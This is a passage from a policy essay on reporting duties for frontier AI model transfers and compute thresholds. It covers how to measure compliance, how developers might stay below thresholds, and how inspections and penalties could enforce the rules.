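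Some proposals call for broader reporting. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers log all access and usage under each user's identity, and suggests that chips could report large-scale use automatically. Such logs would make it harder to hide a divided training run, but they would also record the work of many harmless customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes focusing on the computing used for frontier AI, which reduces the burden because few companies are involved. Security is another reason to prefer this narrower approach.

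Some of the reported information can be public. King & Spalding describe a bill that would create a public registry of frontier models. A list of models and developers would be of little use to a thief, and it would let outsiders notice when a model was missing from it.

### How to tell whether the rule works

Officials should record whether the law required each report, even when the transfer is plainly harmless, and publish every year the share of reports that it did not require. France comes close to doing this. A high share would mean the definition's wording needs work. If the share reached 30% two years running, for example, ministers would have to redraft the definition or publish more examples. This trigger is invented but reasonable.

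To estimate the share of covered transfers that developers report, inspectors need a search that doesn't start from those reports. Each year, they could choose five covered developers at random and examine every licence, hosting contract and large outward copy of data from one quarter. If they found 40 covered transfers and developers had reported 34, the estimated reporting rate would be 85%, give or take about 11 points. This rate is for covered transfers in general, and inspectors could miss a dangerous one that a developer deliberately hid, because the developer might also have altered its logs. Tips from employees and intelligence agencies would provide a partial check.

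Officials should also record when and how old reports help later inquiries. American bank data show that the subjects of most tax-crime investigations already appear in an earlier report, but not whether the report told investigators anything new. It would be enough to record whether the report started the inquiry, added a fact that officials didn't have, or only repeated what they knew. If reports more than five years old hardly ever started an inquiry or added a new fact, the authority could delete them, which would also leave less data to steal.

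The first figures from a comparable system are due on 1 January 2027, when California must publish its first annual report on critical safety incidents, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, say that how California sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape its system for years, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. If the states kept comparable records, they could learn from each other which definitions produce useful reports.

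### Can developers stay below the line?

When a threshold is published, developers know exactly what to avoid. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose ways to close some of the gaps. They would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because the results they reviewed showed a measurable improvement at about that point. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, this is about 2.25 trillion extra tokens, less than half the number needed to pass the European Commission's one-third test.

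Pistillo and Villalobos would also adjust for the computing that a developer saves by building on an existing model, which they estimate at up to a factor of ten. The small distilled model described earlier took about 2.05 × 10²⁴ operations, including the writing of its training text. Multiplying that by ten gives 2.05 × 10²⁵, so the rule would cover the model. These adjustments are rough because the estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. They also complicate the calculation, so it would be better to use them to choose cases for the power that applies below the threshold than to build them into the threshold itself.

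Developers can less easily avoid reporting by splitting up a weight transfer than by splitting up a training run, because the duty to report a transfer doesn't depend on the price or size of the deal. The developer must report the transfer once the recipient can assemble a working copy of the model, however many contracts the transfer involved.

The objection is strongest in the case of a secret developer that trains a model across many small clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers several responses, including limits on the memory of unmonitored clusters and a lower maximum size, which would make tracking more difficult and intrusive. Internet providers could look for suspicious data traffic, though a competent adversary might evade them, and intelligence agencies could search directly. A reporting rule can do little about a developer prepared to break the law on this scale, but it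 can still cover the companies known to have frontier models, which at present hold most of the weights worth stealing.

### Do reports matter if nobody checks them?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the California law has no systematic way to verify compliance and so depends on the press, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. A developer usually knows far more than officials about its own failures and decides whether to report them.

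A dispute over chip exports shows the difficulty. Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had "counted every one" of the chips it shipped to Megaspeed, a firm that allegedly diverted chips to China. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged that statement at a hearing in December. Congress had no independent count to check it against.

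The law that creates the duty to report should also provide for inspections and penalties. The House bill would let the Commerce Secretary inspect records, demand testimony and impose penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. It would also stop governments from using a report to regulate or punish the developer that filed it, except for breaches of the reporting duty. Officials could still act on evidence from elsewhere. This protection makes sense for thefts, where a developer might otherwise keep quiet to avoid blame. It would be too generous for licences, because a developer could report an illegal transfer and then argue that officials had to prove it from other evidence.

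Inspectors would have to rely mainly on contracts, access logs and interviews. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model are not yet reliable enough for regulators. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors could take on some of the inspectors' work by comparing the transfer reports with the access logs during the same visit.

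No design can make a government enforce its own rule. The Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A year later, according to Pillsbury, GAO found that this announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. Developers did not have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule during that year. If the authority had to publish its number of inspections every year, Congress could at least see when enforcement had stopped.
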